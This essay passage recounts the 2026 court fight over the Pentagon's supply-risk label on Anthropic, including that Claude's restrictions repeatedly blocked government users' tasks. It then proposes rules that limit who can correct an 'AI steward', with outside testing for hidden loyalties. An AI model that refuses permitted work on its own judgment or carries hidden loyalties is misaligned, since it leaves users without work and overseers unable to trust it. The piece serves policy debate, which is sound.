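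The threat to stop using Claude was costly to Anthropic but did not win the change Hegseth wanted. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The Pentagon also depended on Claude, and wanted Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months while the department barred other contractors from using the company.

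The government mainly argued that it could not rely on a product whose maker might change it. A Pentagon memorandum cited Anthropic's ability to alter Claude's guardrails and weights. It also cited an executive's questions about how a contractor had used Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. According to the memorandum, this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

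On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority relied on a 2018 law about government purchases of information technology, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant, because the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

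Anthropic told the court that it had no back door into Claude and no remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". In effect, the majority treated supplying the next version as a form of override, a power to correct the model.

Anthropic replies that its limits were open and written into its contracts. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued a government can decline to buy a model it dislikes, without using a designation normally meant for companies from adversary countries. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law targeted deception and sabotage and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced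 Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's point about motive holds for an override. The power to alter an AI that others depend on is a risk even when its holder means well, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide which military operations go ahead. But the same reasoning applies to the Pentagon. If lawfulness were the only limit and the government's own lawyers interpreted it, those lawyers would have the power to decide. Henderson's warning is also relevant to the many-hands argument. A supplier that openly refuses certain uses is one of the hands, and if refusing can get it treated as a security risk, the next supplier has good reason not to refuse.

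The dispute is still in court. In August a federal judge in California had set aside a separate designation made under a different law. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record behind the government's actions "slim", and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in November that the court had found unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals court said it did not disagree with that ruling under the narrower law, but it found no retaliation in its own case.

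On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November, and the designation remained in force. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

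### Limits on the power to correct

Neither the maker of an AI steward nor its most powerful customer should be able to change it alone. One way to prevent that is to set stricter rules for some corrections than for others. A correction that only removes powers could, like a pause, need few votes and take effect at once. One that gives the steward new goals or powers would need many votes, a published text and a delay of perhaps thirty days, so that outside engineers could test the new version for hidden loyalties.

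Ordinary corrections should not be able to change the override itself, including the list of key holders and the number of votes they need. Otherwise a faction that won one vote could change the rules to guarantee that it won every later vote. Changes to those rules could require a separate decision by bodies that have no part in running the steward.

The people who depend on a steward could also have the right to keep the previous version for a few months after a change. The Pentagon could not accept a frozen model for long, but a hospital or a small country might prefer one while it learned how the new version behaved. The old version may contain the fault that the change was meant to fix, so the key holders would need the power to withdraw it in an emergency. They would have to show the fault to outside engineers either before the withdrawal or within days after it.
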